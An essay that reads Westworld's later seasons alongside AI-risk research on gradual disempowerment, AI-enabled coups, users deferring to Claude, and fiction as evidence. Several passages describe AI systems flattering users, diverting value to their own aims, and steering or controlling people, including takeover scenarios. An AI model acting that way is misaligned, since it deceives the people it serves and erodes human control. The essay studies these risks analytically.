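Humans repeat their days in loops, much as the hosts did in the park. TV Obsessive compares the crowd that Hale makes dance in the street to the park's first hosts learning to dance, and remarks how much she has in common with her creators. The A.V. Club's *A battle brews on Westworld* describes her as becoming as petty, or at least as tunnel-visioned, as the people who ran the park.

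The guests and Hale are both cruel, so swapping one for the other doesn't show whether the control was wrong or only the cruelty. Christina is the closest the series has to a kind controller. Most people would probably forgive her for introducing the two women. But she had written everyone in the city, so the women may well have been lonely because of her, and neither could have told her to leave them alone. Peter's death is better evidence that the control itself is wrong than anything Hale does, because Christina's control destroyed him even though she wished him no harm and didn't know he existed.

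A rival reading holds that the reversal is revenge and proves nothing general. Gizmodo Australia calls the city a very impressive act of revenge, and TV Insider also sees Hale as taking out her anger over years of torture. *Review of Westworld, season 4* (Meinecke, 2023) traces her radicalism to the loss of her family in season three and describes her as so full of hatred and disgust for humanity that she harms her own human-looking body. Much of the dialogue fits this reading. Hale tells Caleb that she has made him her pet, and when her copies of him horrify him, she reminds him that humans started such experiments.

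Maeve's conduct also supports the revenge reading. She suffered in the same park as Hale and has more power over machines than almost anyone, yet after the fight against Rehoboam she hid in a cabin for years so that Caleb could live safely with his family. Because Maeve did not respond to captivity by building a tower, Hale's decision to build one seems to reflect something particular to her.

Revenge seems to explain Hale's motives. That doesn't refute the moral claim, because revenge is a response to a wrong, so anyone who calls the city revenge concedes that Delos mistreated the hosts. But revenge can't justify what Hale does, because she targets the wrong people. The Forge held records of four million guests, a tiny share of humanity, and the people the tower controls most completely were children when she infected them.

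### Hosts who would rather stay

Season four also seems to claim that controllers get caught in their own system. Hale intends New York as a stopgap where newly built hosts can enjoy their freedom before they "transcend," or give up their human form. According to IMDb, a drone host cuts out the pearl, which then goes into a larger drone body. But most hosts prefer the pleasures of the city. Hale herself is bored there, and TVLine quotes her saying "The problem is, God is bored" while she plays with a crowd.

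Some hosts want neither the city nor the new body. Hale counts 38, including Hope, who have killed themselves after contact with outliers, and she concludes that humans are infecting her hosts. She questions copy after copy of Caleb, the first human to resist her, to find out how he did it. She lets one copy escape so she can listen to the message he sends his daughter, which is mostly an apology. He then offers his own explanation for the suicides: "Your hosts would rather die than live in your world." Hale snaps his neck and begins questioning copy 279.

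We can't tell from the figure of 38 who is right, because we don't know how many hosts met an outlier and were fine. Nobody checks whether keeping hosts away from outliers ends the suicides, as it should if Hale is right, or whether hosts who have never met one are dying too, as Caleb's explanation implies. Both could also be right, since an outlier could affect a host by telling it something true. William listens to an outlier describe the peace of finding out that her world is a lie, hesitates to shoot her, and begins to doubt his own place in Hale's world.

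Hale's reaction to Caleb's answer recalls a familiar problem for real autocrats. In *The Political Economy of Dictatorship* (1998), the economist Ronald Wintrobe argued that dictators can't know how much support they have, because the people they frighten won't tell them. Hale has made this problem worse by building her hosts from her own code, so when she asks them what is wrong, she is consulting minds derived from her own.

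Hale announces that hosts have one last day to visit the cities, after which she will put the humans in cold storage. This is closer to Rehoboam's method than to the tower's, because she removes the alternative to transcending rather than ordering hosts to transcend. Doux Reviews (2022) notes that few of them line up even then. Hale could still leave, and she is sitting beside her new body when Maeve arrives to fight her. "Caught" is therefore too strong a word, but she has failed to get what she built the city for.

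The host copy of William makes the failure permanent. Upset at losing the city he has been running, he asks for advice from the human William, whom Hale has kept in storage for 23 years. The prisoner tells him that "Civilization is just the lie we tell ourselves to justify our real purpose" (quoted in Gizmodo's *On Westworld, the End of the Worlds Are Nigh*), and that this purpose is to destroy. The copy stabs him, then shoots Maeve, Hale and Bernard. He turns the tower's signal up to maximum and commands everyone to fight to the death. After he leaves, the top of the tower explodes, so nobody can broadcast a different order.

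Christina, who has just had Olympiad's writers destroy their stories, tries to stop the fighting, but the tone overrides her. Freeing people from their storylines did not remove the parasite, so whoever controlled the tower next could still control them. This is the most convincing example of the system backfiring on its makers, because Hale had spent a generation making people unable to refuse orders, including William's.

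Meinecke compares the ending to *R.U.R.*, Karel Čapek's 1920 play about rebellious robots who realize too late that they need humans to give them a purpose. She thinks sentient life ends in both stories. That reading seems too bleak for the play, which ends with the last human sending off two robots in love as a new Adam and Eve.

### Simple machines

Hale needs a parasite to make people predictable, but ordinary surroundings may have some of the same effect. Brett Frischmann, a law professor, and Evan Selinger, a philosopher, argue this in a chapter of a book edited by Werbach (2020). They think that because people generally aren't like "simple machines," which follow a program and are fully predictable, we may need to examine the environment if people consistently start to behave that way. One example in their earlier book, *Re-Engineering Humanity*, is the "I agree" button, which trains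 people to accept contracts without reading them.

Predictability alone is weak evidence that people are being controlled. Pedestrians reliably stop at a red light but would run from an oncoming truck, whereas the people in Hale's street would presumably stand still.

Frischmann and Selinger's main argument adapts a thought experiment by Robert Nozick, who asked whether you would plug into a machine that gave you any experience you liked. Their version, the Experience Machine n.0, is a network of sensors and automated systems that covers the Earth and gives everyone the most happiness at the lowest social cost. They ask whether you would build it. Making decisions and learning things take effort, so the system would tend to do them for us. Since people adapt to what they expect, the easiest way to satisfy them may be to lower their expectations. Building the machine would amount to plugging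 everyone in by force, and Frischmann and Selinger think few people would do that on reflection. When they asked the philosopher Peter Singer, he replied that optimum happiness for all sentient beings, forever, would be worth more than democracy.

Hale's human subjects never chose to plug in either, since she infected them as children, but she isn't trying to make them happy. The hosts are closer to Nozick's original experience machine case, because they have a city full of pleasures and stay even though they can leave. Frischmann and Selinger suspect that most people who learned they were already on the machine would also stay, because they would keep trusting the life they knew.

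One objection is that all social life shapes people. Nobody chooses their first language or their parents' religion, and our dislike of the Experience Machine comes from our upbringing too. Gizmodo Australia asks whether it matters if a robot dictates what you do or your genes and past experiences do. The philosopher Derk Pereboom made a similar point in *Living Without Free Will* (2001). He imagined a murderer whom scientists control directly, one whom they programmed at the start of his life, one whose community trained him strictly, and one in an ordinary deterministic world. He argued that if the man isn't responsible in one case, he isn't responsible in the next.

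Frischmann and Selinger grant that past generations engineered our values, but say that this doesn't make their questions any easier to answer. That is true, but it is a weak reply. Their stronger reply is to ask for surroundings that leave people's lives partly undetermined, and for a freedom to be "off." Parents who teach a child to talk also give the child a way to argue with them, and teachers and friends will influence the child in other ways. In Hale's city, one system scripts people's childhoods, their jobs and their satisfaction with both, and it can override all three at any time. The difference is still one of degree, and Frischmann and Selinger don't say how much shaping is too much. But it matters whether people can get an answer when they object. Peter found the one person who could have changed his story, but she took him for a stalker.

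## Gradual disempowerment compared with the series

Peter's life was ruined by a woman who wrote his story, and he was able to phone her. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control of their lives without any one person directing them. In this scenario, nobody builds a Rehoboam or a tower. Companies, governments and private individuals keep handing work and decisions to AI because each time it is cheaper or better, until people can no longer steer the economy, the culture or the state. Kulveit and colleagues would count that loss as an existential catastrophe if it were permanent, and they think it could plausibly end in human extinction.

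### Institutions that need people

"Gradual Disempowerment" starts from the claim that markets, cultures and governments serve people fairly well today, for two reasons. People push them to by voting, striking or shopping elsewhere. These systems also need people in order to run, which limits how badly they can treat them. Kulveit and colleagues think the second reason is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society that could run without people.

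In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of economic output, and about 60% of output goes to pay for labor, a share that has stayed stable for over a century. You can buy a coffee because many strangers earn a living by growing, shipping and pouring it. They do this for you because you have money, which you probably earn by working. If AI does the work more cheaply, money stops going to workers, and businesses have less reason to make what workers want. A firm that insists on human decisions loses customers to one that doesn't. People also stop training for jobs they expect to disappear, which speeds up the change.

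People could get richer while this happens. In an economy that produces 100 units a year, for example, 60 might go to ordinary people. If output grows to 2,000 and ordinary people get 120, they are twice as rich, but their share has fallen from 60% to 6%, and most of the economy now serves something other than them. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs, for example because AI systems outcompete them for land and energy.

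Culture depends on people too. An ideology that killed all its believers would die out, and this has limited how harmful ideologies can get. That limit would no longer hold if AI systems wrote, spread and read most of what circulates. Kulveit and colleagues give a mostly harmless early example, Sydney, the volatile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted its outbursts online, the posts ended up in training data, and a few lines of prompting could later bring out something like Sydney in other companies' models.

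Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Some governments that rely on oil revenue are already less attentive to their citizens because they don't need taxes from them, and a government that relied on taxes from AI companies could become less attentive too. If it also automated its police and army, it would no longer employ anyone who might refuse to fire on a crowd.

Kulveit and colleagues think these institutions could make each other worse just as easily as they could keep each other in line. Suppose most people lose their wages to AI, and the state responds by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income. People now depend on the state for money, but the state no longer depends on them for taxes, so solving the economic problem has weakened them politically. The companies can also spend some of their profits on lobbying and shaping public opinion. All of this could happen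 without any AI rebelling or wanting power, and with each system doing exactly what its owner asked.

Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop gradual disempowerment. They propose measuring it, for instance by tracking how many major corporate decisions AI makes, and slowing it with taxes on AI revenue and mandatory human oversight of critical decisions. They expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps, because the more a rule costs a company, the more the company gains by getting around it.

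### Objections and replies

The most detailed criticism comes from Tom Davidson, who accepts much of the mechanism but doubts that everyone would lose power. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he points out that if wages disappear, income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. Those people would also be the ones paying for culture, so their tastes would still shape it. He finds it hard to see how the leaders of the United States and China, or the heads of the top AI companies, could lose power if their AI systems were aligned, meaning the systems did what people intended. Honest advisers would warn these leaders of what was coming, and the leaders would be few enough to make a deal with one another. He guesses that a world where all humans lose power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

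Kulveit replied in the comments on Davidson's post that ownership depends on a state willing to enforce it, so the arrangement would depend more on the state. He also argued that culture largely determines what consumers want, so whoever produces most of it also shapes demand. He thinks the person nominally in charge of a large institution often serves it more than controls it. Britain still collects taxes in His Majesty's name, but the monarch, who once had a lot of say in them, now has very little.

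In an interview with Robert Wiblin, David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, also mentions kings, along with the English aristocracy. The aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, but they mostly missed out on the wealth it created.

Another commenter objected that English kings did not lose their power gradually and quietly. Charles I was executed and James II was deposed, and later kings gave up their remaining power partly because they knew this. This is a good objection to the royal example, which looks more like a series of takeovers. The aristocracy is a better precedent, since factory owners overtook the landowners without having to execute them.

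Davidson also thinks society could deal with the problem as it appears, because a slow change leaves time to study it and use AI to help. But Sahoo argues in *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment* (2026) that institutions come to treat human deliberation as inefficient and delegate more of it to AI. People then lose the ability to challenge the results, although they keep their votes and formal authority. If Sahoo is right, a society that waits would lose the skills it needs to respond later.

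Davidson tried to construct the best version of the thesis himself. He imagined about 20 leading AI companies in several rival blocs, selling systems that don't seek power but are slightly misaligned. In this scenario, flattering AI sells better than truthful AI, and people adopt ideologies that justify whatever keeps them competitive. Eventually the systems divert more than 99% of the value they produce to their own aims and give their users the little that remains. He found this more convincing than he had expected, but still thought changes that large were unlikely.

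Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that feedback in these scenarios always makes things worse, and that people rarely strike, revolt or change their minds. As examples of resistance, Jedlička cites the Luddites, who smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and the screenwriters who recently went on strike over AI. The third season of *Westworld* supports this objection, since people riot as soon as they read their files. The scenarios also assume that AI spreads in much the same way everywhere, though the European Union may be better placed than the United States to cushion job losses, and China's government controls deployment more tightly.

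He is probably right that disempowerment is unlikely to go smoothly. But he concedes that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived, and Kulveit and colleagues do consider revolt, arguing that a state with advanced AI might predict unrest and stop it early. So there is good reason to expect people to resist, though less to expect them to succeed.

*Preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions the thesis's assumption that today's institutions serve people well enough to correct themselves. If that assumption is too generous, the rest of the argument needs to be reconsidered. This affects the remedies as much as the diagnosis, because a legislature that already ignores voters is unlikely to pass laws protecting their influence.

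### Six tests

The thesis suggests six questions about any case of lost control. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) supports two of them by classifying gradual loss of control as unintentional and involving many agents. The last question needs a stricter standard than inconvenience. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as people losing meaningful influence with no realistic way of ever regaining it.

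| Test | Rehoboam | Hale's city |
|---|---|---|
| Is the loss slow? | Partly. The machine takes years to build, and its influence spreads through ordinary hiring | Yes. It takes about a generation |
| Is it unplanned? | No. Serac and his brother designed the machine to prevent catastrophes by steering people | No. Hale plans it from the start |
| Is it spread over many actors? | Partly. Many employers act on the files, but one machine writes them | No. Hale controls nearly everything until William takes over |
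| Does competition drive it? | Barely | No |
| Could it happen with well-behaved systems? | Mostly yes | No. The machines in charge have turned on people |
| Is it hard to reverse? | No. Caleb does it with a command | Yes. It ends with humanity close to extinction |

Rehoboam does best on the fifth test. It steers people because Serac built it to, and it obeys Caleb just as readily once he has control. Greater obedience would not have helped its victims.

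The series never shows competition helping Rehoboam spread, and nobody on screen competes with Incite. Competition may well have helped, though, because an employer who ignored the files might hire more people who quit or die, and lose money to rivals who read them.

Shutting down Rehoboam is slightly less final than it looks in the third season. Maeve and Caleb later have to destroy a last copy, and Caleb is badly wounded on that mission. Still, ordinary life has resumed by the start of season four. People had lost a great deal of influence, but they had a realistic way to get it back.

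Hale's takeover of the city passes the first test only in the sense that it takes a long time. Kulveit and colleagues imagine a slow change made up of many small decisions, any of which people could have made differently. Hale's takeover takes a generation because she is waiting for infected children to grow up.

These tests don't define gradual disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues say only that it doesn't need a deliberate scheme, so a planned system could still produce some of the same effects. But the remedy depends heavily on whether there is a planner, and in this respect Rehoboam fits concentrated power much better. It has a founder, a secret and an off switch. An inspector with full access, or a rule that several people must approve its use, might have stopped Serac. Dolores brings him down with a leak and with the help of Caleb, who erases Rehoboam. If thousands of firms had instead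 bought scoring software for their own reasons, a leak would have embarrassed some of them, but Caleb would have had no single machine to erase.

Davidson describes two ways a few people could end up with most of the power. In an AI-enabled coup, they use AI to seize it. In the slower version, the owners of AI let markets run, and everyone else loses influence without anyone seizing power. Serac, who hides his machine and gives orders to world leaders, is much closer to the coup.

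The thesis begins with people becoming unnecessary, but neither story does. Under Rehoboam, Caleb still does construction work, and the system still needs him to kidnap people. Hale's city comes closer at the end. The hosts need people only to play with, not as workers or taxpayers, and Hale eventually plans to do without people entirely. She uses conquest to bring about the outcome Kulveit and colleagues warn of, in which people whom nobody needs end up like cattle on an industrial farm, which feeds and houses them but which they can't influence.

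### Scores, an app and an earpiece

A few scenes in season three do match the thesis closely. The employers who reject Caleb have nothing against him. Each has a forecast that he will die young, cannot see how the machine made it, and has little to gain from questioning it.

A made-up example shows why. Suppose a firm must spend $2,000 to investigate an applicant with a bad score properly, and one in ten such applicants is worth $10,000 to the firm. Investigating ten of them costs $20,000 and brings in $10,000, so a sensible manager doesn't do it. Every other manager makes the same calculation, and the good worker can't find a job anywhere. This is what Sahoo means by institutions that treat human judgment as an expensive bottleneck and rationally get rid of it, a description that fits Caleb's automated recruiter.

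Caleb is shut out of better work, so he relies on Rico, the crime app, where he takes jobs hunting other outliers although he is one himself. The forecast makes him poor, and his poverty leads him to help enforce the system that produced the forecast. Kulveit and colleagues describe the same kind of loop on a larger scale, in which economic and political weakness lead to each other.

Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security forces, and those people can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues think this has limited tyrants, and they worry that AI will remove the check by replacing those people. Rico gets around the check while still using people, by hiding the purpose of their work. It pays Caleb by the job, so he can turn down a kidnapping, but he can't object to a campaign against outliers that he doesn't know exists. The system has also edited his memory, which makes him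 a poor model for real gig workers, but a real app could split up a task just as easily without editing anyone's memory.

The best match comes in the finale. After Serac orders Caleb's death, Maeve hears whispering and realizes that Serac has a hidden earpiece, through which Rehoboam has been feeding him lines to repeat. He outranks everyone at Incite and built the machine, so presumably nobody made him wear the earpiece. In the relative version of disempowerment, Kulveit and colleagues expect politicians to ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law says, while formally making the decisions themselves. Serac goes further than these politicians by letting the machine choose his words.

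Serac's earpiece is one possible answer to Davidson's question of how someone at the very top could be disempowered. Serac keeps his guards and his title but lets an AI make his decisions. Davidson had complained that the thesis was too abstract about how disempowerment might happen, and the scene provides a concrete example, though a television series isn't evidence that real leaders would do this. Davidson thinks handing control to well-aligned AI could be very good and refusing to do so could be a grave mistake, so he could reply that Serac hasn't necessarily lost anything.

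Whether Serac has lost anything depends on how you measure it. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models one person who takes advice from an AI, and defines the person's loss at time t as

Dis(t) = V(alone) − E[V(behavior)]

V(alone) is what the person could have achieved without an adviser. E[V(behavior)] is what they can expect to achieve on their current course. Both are measured by the person's original goals, so an adviser can't eliminate the loss by changing what the person wants.

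Suppose that Serac only ever wanted humanity to survive, and that its chance of survival is 30% if he decides alone and 60% if he obeys Rehoboam. His loss is then minus 30 percentage points, which is a gain. But the model also measures what a person could still achieve by ignoring the advice. Under one of its assumptions, this falls as the person becomes more compliant, until they have their "goals intact and hands tied." Serac reaches this state when Rehoboam stops obeying him and he can't even get it to call the police.

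The model is limited because it always compares a person with their original, unaided self, although people get worse at making decisions when they stop practicing. After years of taking dictation from the machine, Serac may have worse judgment than he did when he built it, in which case taking out the earpiece wouldn't restore what he lost.

### People who ask for the script

Serac is unusual in the series because he seems to have handed over his judgment willingly. Most people steered by Rehoboam don't know it, and most people controlled by the tower can't refuse. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for willing surrender of judgment, among other things, in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, using a tool that summarizes and rates conversations while protecting users' privacy.

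They define situational disempowerment as the extent to which a person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are inauthentic, or their actions don't fit their values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI might convince this person that the forest is scrubland, which distorts a belief. It might pressure them into ranking the economy above the environment when they don't really feel that way. Or it might write a public comment for them that misstates their position.

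A transcript rarely shows what somebody truly values or what they did afterward, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. The most common severe risk, distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, or fewer than 1,500 in the whole sample. About one in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. Rates were higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle.

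Rare problems add up when an AI system has many users. Sharma and colleagues cite a figure of more than 800 million weekly users for ChatGPT. If each had one conversation a week and one in 10,000 went badly wrong, that would be more than 80,000 bad conversations a week, though rates for Claude may not carry over to ChatGPT.

Some users had Claude write their romantic messages across 50 to 100 or more exchanges, with emojis and instructions on how many hours to wait before sending. They asked "what should I say," apparently sent the answer more or less as written, and came back for the next one. Some users who had sent AI-written messages later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me." Others called the AI "Master" and asked its permission for basic decisions.

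Moderate or severe disempowerment potential appeared to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025. This finding comes from conversations on which users chose to submit feedback, and the mix of people who do this may have changed. Sharma and colleagues don't claim to know the cause. The lead researchers work for Anthropic, so they know Claude unusually well, but outsiders can't easily repeat the study.

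The definition also leaves out some of what Kulveit and colleagues fear. A prisoner who understands his situation and acts on his own values counts as situationally empowered. Caleb would more or less count too once Dolores has shown him his file, even though every employer still has it. The definition doesn't treat all reliance as a loss either. Someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars because they have GPS is no worse off, and obeying an adviser counts as disempowering only if it leads to false beliefs, inauthentic judgments or actions that go against the person's values.

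Two members of the team, Raymond Douglas and Duvenaud, also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, and the study suggests how the two kinds of loss might connect. Before AI replaces workers outright, people who use AI assistants will probably outcompete people who don't. If what they produce with AI drifts away from what they value, the economy and culture could start to drift too, while humans still have their jobs. The conversations show that some people already let an assistant make personal decisions for them, but they don't test this account of the economy and culture.

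Users also seem to like it, since they gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential. That is a problem for companies that train on such ratings, as OpenAI found with its flattering version of GPT-4o. Sharma and colleagues leave open whether the higher ratings reflect a flaw in short-term ratings or a lasting human wish to defer. If people do want to defer, a leak like Dolores's wouldn't change much, because these users already know they are taking orders from a machine.

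## What a television plot can show about AI risk

Jonathan Nolan, Lisa Joy and their writers invented Serac's earpiece. The scene resembles the research on real users who let Claude write their romantic messages, but it isn't evidence that the research is right, because the writers could just as easily have given Serac good judgment and no earpiece.

People use a story like *Westworld* in four ways, and each needs different support. The plot is evidence of what will happen only if there is reason to think the writers knew. It works as a thought experiment as long as the events could happen. It works as a shared example for explaining an idea if the audience knows the story and the story matches the idea in the respect that matters. To claim that the series influenced engineers or the public, you need a record of people who changed their designs or their minds because of it.

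### Stories as evidence

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, made the best-known argument against the first use in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007). He argues that stories are a poor basis for forecasts because storytellers have to be interesting rather than right. In an example he borrows from Nick Bostrom, a film in which humanity dies out without warning and nobody replaces it wouldn't be much fun to watch, even if that outcome is more likely than heroes fighting off an army of robots.

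Yudkowsky thinks that correcting for this bias wouldn't be enough, because stories contain no probabilities. He shows this with a parody in which a hero boarding an alien ship has a 30% chance of carrying a titanium sword and a 20% chance of carrying a crowbar. Authors have to choose one possibility, and every choice makes the whole story less likely. Suppose the plot of season three depends on ten independent assumptions, for example that someone builds Rehoboam and that employers trust it. If each is 80% likely, the chance that all ten hold is about 11%. Yet all that detail probably makes the season more convincing to viewers.

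He also thinks that starting from a film skips most of the work of finding a scenario worth considering. AI could turn out in a vast number of ways, so it takes a lot of evidence to identify one scenario that deserves attention, and comparatively little more to confirm it. Someone who asks whether the future will be like *The Matrix* has picked a scenario with almost no evidence. People then adopt the film's assumptions, arguing about which side would win a war between humans and machines without asking whether there would be two sides.

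Yudkowsky caught himself treating fiction as evidence. Someone had argued that connecting brains to computers wouldn't make people much smarter, citing a character in a Vernor Vinge novel who had such a connection and didn't seem very powerful. Yudkowsky indignantly replied that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realized he was defending a fictional character's abilities as if they were real. Anyone who cites Rehoboam to argue that secret forecasting systems end in riots is making the same mistake.

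Authors can also settle questions about their characters that nobody can settle about a real system. In Farmer's *Art of Darkness* (2017), Nolan said that Maeve acts for herself from the moment she gets off the train, and that the first hand-held shot in the series marks the change. His statement settles whether Bernard was right about her, at least about her decision to stay. Engineers have no comparable way to find out whether an AI system is following its training or pursuing some aim of its own.

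### What Nolan and Joy expected

Yudkowsky makes an exception for authors who were trying to forecast, whose choices can be weak evidence of what they expect. Nolan has ruled this out for the androids. When an interviewer asked him in May 2018 whether AI would develop as it does in the series, he said "No, not at all" and called the show "a flight of fancy, and a parable," according to WBUR's *The Popularity Of 'Westworld' Points To Our Anxiety About AI*. He pointed instead to voice assistants, programs that sift through data, and the algorithms behind social media. He described social media as a dress rehearsal for AI, and thought society had failed it badly. Joy agreed that androids weren't the main danger. She was more worried about an intelligence without a body, because people would trust it with their data and assume this had no consequences.

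Nolan was much more willing to call season three a forecast. In Entertainment Weekly's *Westworld showrunner* (2020), he said its world was "basically a straight line" from the present. He described a feedback loop between people's habits and the systems that predict them. As a child he had a television with two dials, and he came across things on it that he would never have chosen. A viewer who sees only what an algorithm expects them to like has fewer chances to develop other tastes, and so becomes easier to predict.

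Nolan also cited Boeing as a real company whose conduct was more cynical than anything his writers could invent. The interviewer followed up on the 737 MAX disasters, in which automated systems forced planes down while the pilots struggled to override them. Nolan called this an appropriate metaphor for a "semiautomatic society" that hands difficult or legally awkward jobs, such as editing the news, to algorithms. These remarks are closer to gradual disempowerment than the show's plot is.

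But he also said that people aren't terrified of these systems because the systems "really don't work" yet, and that nobody watches only what a platform recommends. So his forecast depends on prediction getting a lot better. The Dutch study of births suggests that collecting more records won't be enough, although a bad forecast can still do harm if employers act on it.

In other interviews that spring, Nolan talked more about how the show imagined its setting. *Westworld showrunners hope to make at least one more season* (Selcke, 2020) reported from a Variety interview that he filmed the Los Angeles of 2058 in Singapore because visiting a major Asian city felt to him like traveling 20 or 30 years into the future. Gizmodo's *Westworld‘s Creators Preview What to Expect in the Third Season* summarized a Variety video in which he and Joy described extending present trends into the future and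 comparing people's lives with those of hosts. Extending trends is a reasonable way to design a city for television, but as a way to forecast, it assumes that nothing will interrupt them.

Joy's claims became stronger after ChatGPT appeared. In March 2023 she said the show now looked "like a documentary" (Winter Is Coming, *After ChatGPT, Westworld creator thinks her show looks "like a documentary"*, 2023). She explained part of what she meant in *The Joy of sci-fi* (Pickard, 2023). While writing the series, she had worried less about people hacking machines than about machines hacking people. In her view, anyone who understands a person's core drives can play on them, as targeted advertising already does, so an AI "doesn't even need to be that powerful" to affect whole countries.

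That part of her view has been consistent since at least 2018, and it doesn't depend on androids. "Documentary" is still far too strong a word. She had told Farmer in 2017 that whether AI like the hosts would ever exist was another question. The creators' warnings have also tended to follow the news. Facebook was prominent in them in 2018 and 2020, and chatbots were in 2023. The creators are attentive observers, but their agreement with the headlines adds little independent evidence. Nolan seems to agree. In a 2025 interview with Semafor about *Person of Interest*, his earlier series about a machine that predicts people's actions, he denied having any gift for prophecy and said that the pieces were there for anyone who cared to look.

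### Stories as thought experiments

Yudkowsky's objection is much weaker against someone who isn't forecasting. If you claim that every triangle has some property, a single triangle without it proves you wrong, however rare such triangles are. The same goes for claims about concepts. Suppose somebody defines a safe AI system as one that always obeys its owner. Rehoboam obeys Serac for years and ruins Caleb's life. To reject the definition, you only need to agree that this could happen, however unlikely it is, and that it wouldn't be safe.

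Yudkowsky's own essay uses fiction in a similar way. Readers can see from his hero with the 30% sword that stories can't express probabilities, even if they don't believe in the hero. Philosophers have long relied on such cases. Robert Nozick's experience machine, for example, is just as useful even though nobody has built one.

A thought experiment can go wrong if the case is impossible in a way that viewers don't notice. The series presents a thin book as containing everything about James Delos, and a viewer can watch the whole scene without asking where his memories are. The show only had to film a book, so the scene can't support any conclusion that depends on people really being that simple.

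A television plot can also mislead when its details persuade viewers more than its idea does. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called thought experiments "intuition pumps" and recommended turning their knobs, which means changing one detail at a time to see which of them produces the reaction. Serac murders his business partner, freezes people and has his brother locked up. If he were instead a polite official who ran Rehoboam in secret, many viewers would probably still object, but less strongly. If he then published the forecasts and let people appeal, some of those viewers might accept him. A viewer who hates Rehoboam only because of Serac's crimes has presumably learned nothing new.

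Some of the best lessons from the series don't depend on it. The arithmetic about employers and destitution is enough to prove that an accurate forecast can harm the person it describes, but Caleb's story gives people a reason to do that arithmetic.

### A shared example

A familiar plot makes an idea quicker to explain. You can explain a self-fulfilling forecast in one sentence to someone who has watched season three by mentioning Caleb's job applications. Zarmsky used Incite in this way to discuss the right to privacy.

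The comparison with hosts came up again in 2023, after Joon Sung Park and colleagues released *Generative Agents*. They had put 25 characters run by a language model into a virtual town called Smallville. Each character began with a short description of their job and relationships. The software kept a written record of what each character experienced, retrieved the memories that seemed relevant, drew general conclusions from them and planned the character's day. The researchers gave one character the idea of throwing a Valentine's Day party. She and her friends spread the news, and five of the twelve characters she invited came. When the code became public that August, Jim Fan, an AI researcher at Nvidia, likened the town to a digital Westworld.

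The comparison works well for backstories and daily routines. It works even better for the reveries. Ford's official reason for them was that memories would make the hosts more lifelike, and people rated the Smallville characters less believable when the researchers removed parts of the memory system. But to anyone who has seen the show, the comparison also suggests that the Smallville characters are suffering or about to revolt. Their memories were lines of text about breakfast and the party, and nothing in the experiment supports either idea.

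The framing problem that Yudkowsky warned about also affects arguments about policy. If people think of Rehoboam whenever someone mentions hiring software, they will look for a villain and an off switch, even when there is neither. Restating an argument without any names from the show can help guard against this. For example, it still makes sense that employers who never hire people with bad scores can't find out whether the scores were wrong. But without the plot, nothing supports the claim that scoring software will collapse once people see their files.

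*Westworld* is also becoming less useful as an example because fewer people know it. Nolan told Semafor that people talk to him about *Person of Interest* more than about almost anything else he has made. Inverse noted in its tenth-anniversary article that viewers now have to rent *Westworld* because no streaming service carries it.

The Inverse article calls the show's warning prescient, but the warning is so broad that it is hard to say what would have counted against it. The article says that real people show the same cruelty as the guests and that AI is making humans look outdated, but it puts the park itself at least a few decades away. It also rates the first season, with its androids, above the later story outside the parks, which it calls boring. Nolan, by contrast, thought in 2018 that the androids were the part that wouldn't come true.

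### Influence on policy and the public

Fiction has sometimes changed policy. The best-documented case is in Fred Kaplan's *Dark Territory* (2016). In June 1983, Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames*, in which a teenager breaks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. A few days later he asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like that could really happen. Vessey looked into it and reported that the problem was much worse than the president thought. In 1984 Reagan signed a directive on the security of government computers.

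Reagan got a question from the film and evidence from Vessey's inquiry, so Yudkowsky's argument doesn't count against what he did. The film alone would have been a poor reason for him to sign anything.

The evidence about public opinion is weaker. In 2023 Brooke Gladstone, the host of On the Media, said that malevolent depictions of AI had influenced how people felt about it, which is plausible but only an assertion. Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter measured something similar in a 2018 survey of Americans, finding that people who had seen more films with frightening armed machines were more opposed to autonomous weapons. However, people who already distrust such weapons may be more drawn to the films.

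There is no story on record about *Westworld* comparable to the Reagan one, in government or in an AI company. The series may still have had influence, since engineers rarely write down which television shows they were thinking about. The only confirmed use of it by AI safety researchers is in a test that includes *Westworld* in a list of hundreds of titles, though there may well be others.

### SciFi-Benchmark

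In *SciFi-Benchmark*, Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025) examined whether current AI models would make better choices than the machines in science fiction. They asked a language model to list works in which a robot or AI makes an ethical or unethical decision. For each work, the model described the important moments, what the machine did and what else it could have done. This produced 9,056 questions and 53,384 possible answers from 824 titles.

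*Westworld* is in the list three times, as the 1973 film, the HBO series and the first-season finale, "The Bicameral Mind." Some other entries are plain duplicates, so the list has fewer than 824 separate works. Ninety-five entries are nonfiction books about AI and related subjects.

Three people then judged 264 answers to 51 of the questions. These came from six works, including *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *WALL-E*, but not *Westworld*. The main results cover the 189 answers that all three judges agreed on. The fictional machines' own decisions matched human judgment 21.2% of the time. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, asked whether each answer was desirable, matched it 79.4% of the time. Random guessing would score about 52%.

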